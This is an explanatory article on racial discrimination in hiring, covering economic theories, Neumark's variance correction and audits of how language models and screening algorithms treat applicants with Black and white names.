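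Even these results do not clearly distinguish between the two theories. Large organisations may discriminate less because they are better at assessing individuals, which would fit statistical discrimination. But their staff may instead be following rules that also restrain prejudice. When vacancies are easy to fill, employers can act on either dislike or low expectations.

The evidence doesn't support a single figure for how much discrimination is due to taste. Beliefs matter, since measured beliefs account for much of the gap in Abel and Burger's experiment. But accurate beliefs about productivity are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because relevant information often doesn't remove the penalty.

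### A gap without bias against the average

Heckman and Siegelman raised a more fundamental objection in 1993. If the qualities employers can't see vary more in one group than in another, employers can treat the two groups differently without disliking either one or expecting less of it on average. A numerical example shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose employers call back applicants whose total quality exceeds a threshold. Total quality is the sum of what the résumé shows and a part employers can't see. The unseen part averages 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 in group A and 0.8 in group B.

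| Quality shown on the résumé | Group A called back | Group B called back | Callback ratio (B ÷ A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit below the bar | 15.9% | 10.6% | 0.67 |
| Exactly at the bar | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 1 unit above the bar | 84.1% | 89.4% | 1.06 |

An applicant with a weak résumé needs unusually good unseen qualities to meet the employer's standard, and these are more common in group A, whose unseen qualities vary more. An applicant with a strong résumé falls short only if those qualities are unusually bad, which is also more common in group A. The same employers therefore seem to discriminate against group B in an experiment with weak résumés and against group A in one with strong résumés.

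Employers in a correspondence experiment never observe these qualities. Neumark explains that the argument works only if something makes their decisions vary. For example, employers might guess differently about the same applicant, or the qualities might matter more at some firms than at others.

The ratio of 0.67 for weak résumés matches the one Bertrand and Mullainathan measured in Boston and Chicago, so the problem could be large. But it would explain their result only if unseen qualities varied less among Black applicants than among white applicants, because in this model the more variable group has the advantage when the typical résumé falls short of the bar. A callback rate below 50 percent means that the typical résumé did fall short, and the rate was below 50 percent in all the large American experiments.

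### How Neumark's correction works

Neumark's solution is to compare how much better qualifications help each group. If unseen qualities vary greatly, they decide more cases, and what the résumé shows matters less. The relative effect of qualifications therefore reveals the relative variation. In symbols:

callback rate for group A = Φ(q − c)

callback rate for group B = Φ((q − c − d) ÷ s)

The quality shown on the résumé is q, and c is the bar an applicant must clear. The penalty d comes from dislike of group B or from a low estimate of its average quality. The standard deviation of unseen quality is s for group B and 1 for group A. Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above its mean.

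In the table above, group A's callback rates of 15.9 and 84.1 percent correspond to z-values of −1 and +1, so the better résumé adds 2. Group B's rates of 10.6 and 89.4 percent correspond to −1.25 and +1.25, so the same improvement adds 2.5. Dividing 2 by 2.5 gives s = 0.8. Multiplying group B's −1.25 by 0.8 gives −1, the same as for group A, so d is zero and the gap does not come from a penalty.

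If group B's rates had instead been 4.0 and 77.3 percent, the z-values would have been −1.75 and +0.75. The difference is again 2.5, so s is still 0.8. But −1.75 × 0.8 is −1.4, which is 0.4 lower than for group A, so the corrected estimate would be a penalty of 0.4.

The method requires résumés of different quality, which many experiments don't include. It also assumes that employers think a given qualification improves an applicant by the same amount in either group. Researchers can partly check this assumption when the résumés vary in several qualifications. If only s differs between the groups, the effects of experience, honours and language skills should all differ by the same proportion.

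### What the correction found

The correction raised the estimated penalty for a Black name in the Boston and Chicago data from about 3 percentage points to between 5 and 9, depending on which characteristics Neumark included. He estimated that Black applicants' unseen qualities varied 15 to 37 percent more than those of white applicants. With weak résumés, this greater variation would have helped Black applicants and hidden part of the penalty. However, these estimates are imprecise, and the difference in variation could be due to chance.

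Neumark and Rich later applied the method to every suitable experiment they could find. Their results for callbacks by ethnicity or origin were:

| Applicants | Original effect (points) | Corrected effect (standard error) | Relative variation, s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, United States | −3.0 | −7.0 (4.0) | 1.26 |
| Middle Eastern men, Sweden | −9.5 | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| Chinese, Canada | −5.3 | −13.1 (4.6) | 1.46 |
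| Indian, Canada | −5.6 | −10.1 (4.1) | 1.26 |
| Pakistani, Canada | −7.3 | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
| Chinese with an English first name, Canada | −6.3 | −2.9 (5.4) | 0.84 |
| Greek, Canada | −3.5 | −16.9 (20.8) | 1.54 |
| British, Canada | −3.1 | +3.1 (4.5) | 0.75 |
| Turkish men, Belgium | −8.2 | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
| Malay compared with Chinese, Malaysia | −15.2 | +24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |

The original studies gave 13 estimates, including three other results on interviews for Turkish applicants and on gay and lesbian applicants in Cyprus. All 13 indicated discrimination, but only six still did after correction, and the American one passed only a lenient test of statistical significance.

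Several of these estimates failed mainly because the correction made them less precise. The corrected penalty for Pakistani applicants in Canada is almost the same as the original, but its standard error rose from 0.9 to 7.8 points. The Belgian study had only 736 applications. The only clear reversal, in Malaysia, depends on Malay applicants' unseen qualities varying about a ninth as much as those of Chinese applicants, which is hard to believe. Neumark and Rich have no doubt that discrimination occurs in many countries, but they consider the evidence from hiring experiments less robust than it seems.

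All seven estimates from four rental experiments still showed discrimination after correction. Neumark and Rich suggest that landlords care mostly about whether a tenant can pay, so they have less to guess about when they read an application.

Limited attention may bias the correction. If many employers stop reading when they see a minority name, every qualification will help minority applicants less, in roughly the same proportion. In the correction, this would be mistaken for greater variation in unseen qualities, and the check on several qualifications might not reveal the error. When Neumark simulated one case in which qualifications had unequal effects, the correction got the size of the penalty wrong but not its direction, and it did not produce a penalty where none existed.

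Neumark traces the whole problem to the narrow range of résumés in a typical experiment. Real applicants range from weak to strong, so an experiment with only weak résumés can exaggerate or hide the disadvantage the group faces overall. Using résumés that match the range employers normally receive would avoid this, but experimenters rarely know that range.

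## How can a machine come to treat names differently?

Software can treat names differently without any dislike of the people who have them. An early case came to light in December 1986, when two lecturers at St George's Hospital Medical School in London told Britain's racial equality commission that the program used for the school's initial screening of applicants discriminated against women and people with non-European names. According to a medical editorial reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin.

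A screening system can come to treat names differently because of the past hiring decisions or ordinary text it was trained on, later training meant to improve its answers, the way it splits rare names into pieces, or other details that reveal ethnicity. The evidence is much better for some of these causes than for others.

### Learning from past decisions

Suppose a firm uses its old applications to train a program to predict which applicants will get a callback. Training adjusts the program until its predictions fit the past callbacks as closely as possible. If recruiters called back applicants with Black names less often, the program becomes more accurate by giving those names lower scores. Trained on the experiment by Kline and colleagues, it would score an average application at about 25 percent with a white name and 23 percent with a Black one. The firm would then treat the scores as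 a measure of merit.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes this as perhaps the most important way that the choice of what to predict can introduce bias. Managers' assessments and customers' ratings cause the same problem, because they are also human judgements.

The program can also learn subtler patterns. In Boston and Chicago, better résumés seemed to help white applicants more than Black ones. If that difference is real, a flexible program trained on such records would give less weight to the same qualifications when the applicant was Black, even if the difference arose only because recruiters stopped reading after seeing the name.

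The result can be the opposite if the program predicts how well employees perform. Rambachan and Roth (2019) show why in *Bias In, Bias Out?*. Suppose a résumé suggests a performance score of 60, for Black and white applicants alike. At the interview, the manager learns something that is never recorded, and it moves the estimate up or down with a standard deviation of 10. A prejudiced manager hires white applicants whose estimate is above 60 but Black applicants only if it is above 65. The manager therefore hires 50 percent of the white applicants with this résumé and 31 percent of the Black ones. But the Black applicants who are hired needed a higher estimate, so they perform better on average than the white ones.

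A program that sees only the résumé and the applicant's race would learn the following from these records:

| What the program predicts | Records used | White applicant | Black applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the manager hires the applicant | All applicants | 50% | 31% |
| Performance, counting rejected applicants as zero | All applicants | 34 | 22 |
| Performance | Only those hired | 68 | 71 |

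In the last row, the program favours Black applicants because the manager was prejudiced against them. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. (Both scores in that row are too high, since the true average for everyone with this résumé is 60.)

Bias reversal happens only if the manager knows something relevant that the data lack, the prejudice holds Black applicants to a higher standard, and the firm measures performance fairly. If managers also underrate the Black employees they hire, the advantage could disappear. In the hiring model in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022), the firm does better with a program that reverses bias than with one that inherits it if past prejudice was below a certain level, and worse if prejudice was greater.

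Rambachan and Roth proved these results mathematically, then checked them in a simulation based on records of police searches in New York. As they made the simulated police more biased against Black pedestrians, a program that predicted who would be searched put more Black pedestrians in the high-risk half, while one that predicted whether a search would find contraband put fewer there. So there is little doubt that software trained on biased decisions can inherit the bias. Rambachan and Roth also note that hiring algorithms are commonly trained on human decisions.

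### Associations learned from text

A language model can learn about names without ever seeing a hiring decision. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, examined an embedding built from 840 billion words of web text, in which each word had 300 numbers. They compared names with pleasant words, such as "love" and "peace", and unpleasant ones, such as "murder" and "filth":

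association of a name = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

effect size = (average association of white names − average association of Black names) ÷ standard deviation across all the names

The names came from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, except for a few that were too rare in the text, which left 16 per group. The white names were closer to the pleasant words than the Black names were, with an effect size of 1.50 (the maximum is 2) for one list of words and 1.28 for another. Flowers compared with insects also scored 1.50.

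The effect size measures how cleanly two groups of words separate, not how far apart they are, so that comparison sounds more alarming than it should. If three white names had associations of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 and three Black names had 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the effect size would be about 1.8, and it would stay the same if all six numbers were ten times larger. A lower score also doesn't mean that a name is unpleasant. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found that both groups' names were closer to words for positive emotions than to words for negative ones, but white names more so.

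This research also involved no hiring decision. In an early draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) assumed that closeness to pleasant words corresponded to an invitation to interview. In the later version, they warned only that résumé-screening software may produce prejudiced outcomes if it absorbs stereotypes.

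Newer systems still show such associations. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied the same test to job advertisements in two recent embedding models and found large gender associations, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. The paper calls this indirect evidence, because the embedding models were not the chat models whose hiring decisions it tested.

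The evidence on race is weaker. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked small language models which of two names better fitted a sentence, such as one about a new director managing ten teams. In 300,000 answers from five models, race had less influence than gender, age or the name's popularity. Three models leaned towards names common among white people, and two leaned very slightly the other way.

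It is well established that machines learn associations with names from text, but much less clear that these associations determine who gets an interview.

### Post-training can shrink or reverse a gap

A base model is a language model that has learned only from raw text. Developers then post-train it, using example answers and feedback to make it follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Comparing the model before and after shows what post-training changed.

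Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten models in *Monocultural Biases*, using the names from the experiment by Kline and colleagues. Each model chose between two applicants for a job, and the researchers varied the name and graduation date of one of them. They covered 76 occupations and ran 121,600 comparisons on each version of each model. On average, post-training raised the callback rate for Black names relative to white ones by 1 to 2 percentage points.

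Two models produced nearly all of that change. Before post-training, Google's Gemma 3 penalised Black names by 7.1 points and IBM's Granite 4 by 6.5. Afterwards, Gemma's penalty was 0.2 points and Granite favoured Black names by 1.0. Without these two models, the average change was close to zero. The change for older applicants was more consistent. Post-training lowered their callback rate by 3.6 points on average, and lowered it in eight of the ten models.

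Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, found a clearer effect for race. In ten matched pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training increased Black candidates' advantage from roughly 2 percent to roughly 10 percent higher odds of selection. But the résumés in the study stated the candidate's race explicitly, in a block of demographic information.

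That difference may explain why the two results don't match. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) signalled users' race to three language models in several ways and asked for medical, salary and legal advice. When only a first name signalled race, the models gave Black and white users nearly the same advice on average. The advice differed more often when the user's race was stated. Post-training may therefore affect a model's response to the word "Black" much more than its response to the name Lakisha.

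Results from base models are also hard to interpret. In tests by Wang and colleagues, base models hardly responded to qualifications. A base model that shows no racial gap may just be choosing almost at random, so the lack of a gap is not good evidence that it learned no racial associations from text.

One possible reason that post-training favours Black candidates is that training examples about racial equality spill over into hiring decisions. Wang and colleagues looked at Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. Of 110,295 safety-related training examples, 5.1 percent mentioned race and 4.6 percent mentioned disability, but examples that advocated equality were 40 percent less common for disability than for race. Post-training also shifted the model's internal processing in favour of Black candidates and, in its final layers, against disabled ones. These findings fit the explanation,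 but it remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not remove the examples and retrain the model.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* offers a similar explanation for why newer models do not favour white names although an older one did, but it did not test post-training directly. The before-and-after comparisons are better evidence. They show that post-training can change how a model treats race, but not that it always does or that the change results in equal treatment.

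### Rare names

Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A common name is often a single token, while a rare one may be split into several. A rare name also appears less often in the training data, so the model has less to learn from.

Splitting names into tokens affects ethnic groups differently. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, examined 5,748 American first names and found that white names were more likely than others to be a single token in BERT, an early language model. They then put 686 names into questions about everyday social situations and recorded which wrong answers misled the model for each name. The pattern of mistakes differed between single-token Black and white women's names, and also between Black women's names of one token and of three, so neither splitting nor ethnicity alone explained the differences. The results were weaker for two other early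 models.

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that small English-language models gave a string of letters more probability when it was a single token than when it was split into smaller ones. This could lead a model to treat names differently if it has to answer with the name of the applicant it prefers, as in the experiment by Bone and colleagues. It is less obvious why tokenisation would matter if the model only answers "yes" or "no".

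Bhetwal and colleagues found no visible relationship between the number of tokens in a name and how often their models chose it, even though those models answered with a name. It is still conjecture that token count affects current models' hiring decisions.

### Details that reveal ethnicity without a name

A proxy is a detail that predicts ethnicity, such as a postcode, a club or a language. A program that uses proxies can reproduce a gap between ethnic groups even after the firm has deleted every name.

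Suppose recruiters called back 10 percent of majority applicants and 8 percent of minority applicants, wherever they lived. The two groups are the same size, and 80 percent of minority applicants live in the north of the city while 80 percent of majority applicants live in the south. A program is trained on these callbacks using applicants' addresses but not their names. It gives northern applicants a score of 8.4 percent (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 10) and southern applicants 9.6 percent. The average score is then 8.64 percent for minority applicants and 9.36 percent for majority applicants, a gap of 0.72 percentage points.

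The address alone reproduces more than a third of the original 2-point gap, although recruiters never cared about addresses. It also lowers the scores of majority applicants who live in the north. With more proxies, the program could identify the groups more accurately and reproduce more of the gap. A test that changed only the name would not detect this gap, because the program ignores names.

Rambachan and Roth show that removing race from the data makes no difference to the predictions if the remaining details identify a group perfectly. The program still inherits bias if it predicts human decisions, and can still reverse that bias if it predicts performance. If the details identify the group imperfectly, the effect of past prejudice on the average gap can change direction.

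The way an applicant writes could be another proxy. In the advice experiment by Tonneau and colleagues, rewriting a question in African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, often changed the models' answers when a first name did not. This changed the question's wording as well as the racial signal, so the models may have been reacting to the language itself, but the effect would be the same for an applicant whose cover letter got a lower score.

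Proxies can reproduce a gap between groups as a matter of arithmetic. How much they do so in a particular system depends on what the applications contain and what the developer trained the system to predict.

### How a cutoff magnifies a small difference

A small difference in scores can become a large difference in who gets an interview. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution in two groups of 10,000 applicants, and that group B's average is 0.1 standard deviations lower than group A's. The system passes everyone above a cutoff:

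| Cutoff | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% of group A | 5,000 | 4,602 | 0.92 |
| Top 5% of group A | 500 | 405 | 0.81 |
| Top 1% of group A | 100 | 76 | 0.76 |

The scores are the same in every row, but the impact ratio falls as the employer becomes more selective. It drops below 0.8, the threshold for scrutiny in the United States, when the system passes fewer than about 4 percent of group A. The ratio falls because a normal distribution thins out quickly at its far end, so a small shift in scores removes a larger share of the people above a high cutoff than above a low one. A developer who reports only the average difference in scores could therefore make a system look fairer than it is in use.

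When a firm uses a cutoff, a small difference in scores can decide which of two otherwise identical applicants gets an interview. The program trained on past callbacks gave an average application a 25 percent chance of a callback with a white name and 23 percent with a Black one. These are averages across 108 companies, most of which had only small gaps. If a firm interviews everyone who scores above 24 percent, it will interview every such applicant with a white name and none with a Black name. The name won't change the outcome for applicants who score far from the cutoff.

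### How the machine differs from a recruiter

In Becker's model, a prejudiced employer gives up profit to avoid a group. A program has no such preference, but if it learns to predict that employer's decisions, it will act as if it had one. If customers' or managers' attitudes change, the program's scores won't change until somebody retrains it.

Statistical discrimination is a closer match, since a predictive program also uses group averages in place of missing information about a person. Wang and colleagues found this behaviour in language models. When a résumé had no work experience, post-training introduced an extra penalty for Black candidates that lowered their odds of selection by about 5 percent. When skills were visible, post-trained models weighted them more heavily for Black candidates than for white candidates, and on a typical résumé this outweighed the penalty. The researchers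 could not tell whether the models' implied assumptions about the groups were accurate.

Some employers seem to skip minority applications to save time. A program also has no need to do this, because it can process every résumé in full.

The largest difference may be that one program can apply the same rule at many firms. Human discrimination varies widely between companies, so an applicant whom one firm rejects because of her name can still succeed at another. If all firms used the same system, its bias would affect her at every one. But a single fair system could remove discrimination at the firms that discriminate most, and correcting one program is easier than correcting thousands of recruiters.

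An applicant rejected by one model may not fare much better with others. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of their ten models preferred the rival more than half the time. If each model had rejected a random half of applicants, about 1 percent would have been excluded. The actual figure was 5.6 percent for the base models and 17.3 percent for the post-trained ones. Most of the increase after post-training seems to have come from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which is partly a sign that they had become better at the task. But the post-trained models' exclusion rates also varied between demographic groups, from 12.2 to 21.7 percent. Age accounted for most of that variation, and race for much less.

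### Does human bias make machine bias inevitable?

People often argue that machines trained on human data will discriminate because humans do. The argument is strong for a program that predicts a firm's past callbacks. If the callbacks were biased and the applications contain names or good proxies, the program will learn the bias unless somebody prevents it.

It is weaker for other systems. A program that predicts the performance of people already hired may favour the group that managers discriminated against. Rambachan and Roth also point out that software trained on the decisions of an employer who practised affirmative action could learn a preference for a minority.

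Most of the text used to train general-purpose language models has nothing to do with hiring. It contains both stereotypes and arguments against them, and either could influence the model more when it reads a résumé. Eight of the ten base models that Bone and colleagues tested either favoured Black names slightly or came within about a point of equal treatment. Developers change base models further in post-training.

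None of this makes a language model safe for hiring. An employer could further train a model that treats names equally on the company's past hiring decisions, which could bring back the recruiters' gap. The origin of the data is a reason to suspect bias, but only a test of the finished system can show its size and direction.

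## What happens when language models are given the same test?

In nearly all of the large American experiments, employers called back applicants with Black names less often than those with white names. Researchers have run similar tests on dozens of language models, with less consistent results. Tests published in 2024 found bias towards white names in some cases and Black names in others. Newer models mostly treat the two alike or slightly favour Black names, usually by a smaller margin than employers favoured white names.

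### Tests of older models

In an early study, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which convert a whole document into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two documents are. An employer could use one to find the résumés closest to a job description. Wilson and Caliskan took 554 résumés from nine occupations and added first names typical of Black or white Americans, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally common in both groups. For each of 571 job descriptions, they selected the most similar 10 percent of résumés and checked whether Black and white names were equally common among them.

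They repeated this for every model and occupation. White names were significantly more common among the selected résumés in about 85 percent of the tests, and Black names in about 9 percent. When they compared only men's names, white names did better in every test.

The 85 percent is the share of tests that showed a statistically significant difference. It doesn't measure how large the difference was, and with more than three million comparisons between résumés and job descriptions, even a small one could be significant.

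The result also depended on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to match the ratio of white to Black people in the United States population. When they instead chose white names about as frequent as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9 percent of tests and white names in 22.2 percent.

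The first comparison is closer to what real applicants would experience, since white names are more common, but the second better tests whether the models respond to race itself. Both are imperfect because the two most frequent names on the first list of white women's names were May and Hope, and counts of those words in text also include the month and the ordinary noun.

Chat models showed less consistent gaps. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) asked five models to write an email telling an applicant whether they had got the job. The prompt gave the applicant's first name and, in most cases, the job and a phrase about their qualifications. It did not give the decision, so the model had to make one. The study used 300 names and 820 versions of the prompt, and collected more than two million emails.

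They compared six groups: white, Black and Hispanic men and women. The gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates was 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Hispanic men had the lowest rate in three of the five models. If we average men and women, Black names had a higher rate than white names in three models, by 0.8 to 1.0 points, and a lower rate in two, by 0.4 and 1.6 points.

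Names mattered most for borderline applicants. One model, Mistral 7B, accepted at least 98 percent of "highly qualified" applicants and fewer than 1 percent of unqualified ones, whatever their names. Among the "somewhat qualified", it accepted 52.8 percent of white men, 51.2 percent of Black women, 45.1 percent of Hispanic men and 42.9 percent of white women. The gap of about ten points between white men and white women would look smaller in an average over all applicants.

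Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used more realistic material, 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcribed video interview. They made eight versions of every application, for men and women from four ethnic groups, by changing the name, the pronouns and other revealing details. Eight models rated the applicants from 1 to 5. Most models gave Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher ratings than white ones.

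The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), reports differences in the same direction. According to its supplement, which covers eleven models, the differences in ratings would change hiring rates by a few percentage points. The change would be largest if an employer hired only applicants with the top rating.

The district has many Black and Hispanic pupils, so the models might have rated minority teachers higher as a better fit. To check this, Gaebler and colleagues replaced the district's name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia. They ran this check only on GPT-3.5, which still rated minority applicants higher.

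Another large test found that the effect of race differed between men and women. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80 out of 100, about 35 percent of applicants would get a job. Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to be hired than similar white men, while Black women would be 1.7 points more likely and white women 1.4 points more likely.

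A Black name therefore put men 1.4 points lower but women 0.3 points higher. Averaging the two gives a penalty of about half a point, which describes neither group well. Kline and colleagues found the opposite pattern among large employers, where a Black name hurt women more than men. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, a summary of the published version, the researchers report consistent results across models from different developers.

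### Fourteen models and one question

In June 2026, Zhenyu Gao, Wenxi Jiang and Yutong Yan published a broader test, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, which compared fourteen models from eight developers. They modelled the names and résumé details on the experiment by Kline and colleagues, and wrote four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real job postings, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.

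The researchers showed each model one applicant at a time and instructed it to act as a hiring manager, answering "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a telephone interview. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero.

| Model | Year | Answered yes | Yes only to the white name | Yes only to the Black name | Callback gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
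| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | 2.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 |
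| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

A negative gap means that the model favoured Black names. (The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, which appears to be a year too early.)

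If a model gives both applicants in a pair the same answer, that pair adds nothing to the gap. The whole gap comes from the pairs that split. GPT-3.5 answered yes only to the white name in 953 pairs and only to the Black name in 443, so its gap is

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 510 ÷ 24,024 = 2.12%

If race made no difference, the split pairs should divide about evenly, like coin tosses. Gao and his colleagues checked this with McNemar's test, in which b and c are the two counts of split pairs:

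test statistic = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. For GPT-3.5 it is 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186, so chance is not a plausible explanation. For GPT-5.4 mini it is 32² ÷ 1,775, or about 0.6, which is consistent with a model that treats the two groups alike.

Of the thirteen later models, seven clearly favoured Black names and four showed no detectable gap. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, showed gaps that met the usual threshold for statistical significance but not the stricter one appropriate for testing fourteen models at once. None of the thirteen favoured white names.

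### A zero gap can hide many changed answers

A model with no racial gap may still give different answers to applicants who differ only in name. GPT-5.4 mini had a gap of just 0.14 points, yet it gave the two applicants different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4 percent of the total. Among the four models without a detectable gap, this share ranged from 3.7 percent for Llama 3.3 to 11.7 percent for GPT-oss-120b.

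The 11.7 percent is more serious than it sounds because GPT-oss-120b gave a yes to only 13 percent of the 48,048 applicants, or about 6,250. Of those, 2,803 were in split pairs, which leaves about 1,720 pairs in which both applicants got a yes. So in about 62 percent of the pairs where at least one applicant got a yes, the other got a no despite having the same qualifications.

One possible reason is that the model reacts to particular names in ways that have little to do with race. It might answer yes to Ebony and no to Emily for one job, and the reverse for another. These reactions would cancel out in the average but still determine who gets an interview.

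The other possibility is that the model would have given different answers even to the same application. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that a temperature of zero makes this less likely but does not rule it out. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* does not report sending the same application twice, so we cannot tell how many pairs got different answers because of the name. Random changes should favour each group about equally often, so they cannot explain the 510 extra pairs in which GPT-3.5 favoured the white applicant.

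Human recruiters may be just as inconsistent, but a correspondence experiment cannot show this as directly. In Boston and Chicago, employers favoured the white applicants in 111 cases and the Black applicants in 46, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. The ratio for GPT-3.5 was 2.2 to 1, but the résumés in the human cases differed in content as well as name.

### Did the direction of bias reverse?

Gao and his colleagues conclude that bias changed direction between generations of models. The evidence about the later generation is fairly strong. All thirteen models, from eight developers, had gaps that were at or near zero or in favour of Black names, with an average of about 0.8 points. But the results are not independent, because every model judged the same applicants. If the white names happened to be unappealing for some reason other than race, all the results could have shifted in the same direction.

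The evidence about the earlier generation is much weaker, because it consists of GPT-3.5 alone. Gaebler and colleagues tested other models from 2023, such as Claude 2, and mostly found higher ratings for minority applicants. GPT-3.5 itself did not favour white names in every test:

| Test | Task for GPT-3.5 | Result for Black names compared with white names |
|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Answer yes or no to a short profile | 2.1 points fewer yeses |
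| An, Huang and colleagues | Score a fictitious résumé | 1.4 points fewer men above the cutoff, 0.3 points more women |
| An, Acquaye and colleagues | Write an email with a decision | 0.4 points fewer acceptances |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate a real teaching application | Higher ratings |

Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so these researchers may not all have tested the same version. They also used different applicant names and jobs. But if one model can produce all four results, one test in 2023 and another in 2026 are not enough to establish a trend.

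The later models did not move steadily towards equal treatment either. The gap shrank across OpenAI's models, from 2.12 points in 2023 to −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the test, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names, and two Llama models from the same year had gaps of −3.01 and −0.16.

The test was also far simpler than a real hiring decision. The models saw the company's name, the job title, the location and the date, but no description of the work. The researchers used only one prompt and turned off the hidden reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini can do before answering. An employer would probably supply the full advertisement and might let the model reason at length.

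It is hard to know how much these simplifications matter. When Gaebler and colleagues reworded their prompt in four ways, or stopped asking GPT-3.5 to summarise the application before rating it, the racial differences changed only modestly. But Keita and colleagues report that Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates when they added realistic context.

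Gao and his colleagues also tested every model except Grok 4.1 Fast for sex discrimination, using the same postings and similar applicants. GPT-oss-120b answered yes to 13 percent of applicants in the racial test but 45 percent in the sex test. A difference that large suggests something besides the applicants changed between the two runs, so that model's results deserve less weight.

The results for sex discrimination followed a similar pattern to those for race. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

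### Other ethnic groups and other decisions

Most of these tests compare Black and white Americans. In those that include more groups, the order of the groups changes from model to model. In *FAIRE* (2025), which compared scores for résumés from different racial groups, GPT-4o favoured Asian applicants, especially in information technology and business development. Llama 3.3 70B gave Asian applicants the largest penalty of any group, particularly in finance. When the models ranked résumés instead of scoring them, GPT-4o placed Black applicants well above Native American ones.

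*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight widely used AI platforms with matched résumés and also found that racial effects varied with the job and the platform. Several platforms that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. A system that gives nearly everyone the same score will show little or no racial gap, but it won't help an employer choose whom to interview.

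Keita and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and a DeepSeek model, to estimate a salary for each candidate, suggest ten suitable jobs and write a short recommendation, rather than decide whether to interview the candidate. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and white. Each model assessed every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with training in fairness.

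Besides the name, the versions differed in title (such as Mr. or Ms.), pronouns, and a line about the applicant's affiliations, which for some groups mentioned a language. The men's and women's versions also used different descriptive words. The results therefore measure the combined effect of the name and these other cues.

The gender gap in salary was modest but consistent. On average, men's versions received higher estimates from every model in both roles, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent. Racial differences were much less consistent. Comparing six groups in pairs gives 15 comparisons for men and 15 for women. With the models acting as ordinary recruiters, the number of statistically significant differences out of 30 was:

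| Model | Significant racial differences in salary |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17 |
| DeepSeek | 16 |
| Mistral | 5 |
| Llama | 0 |

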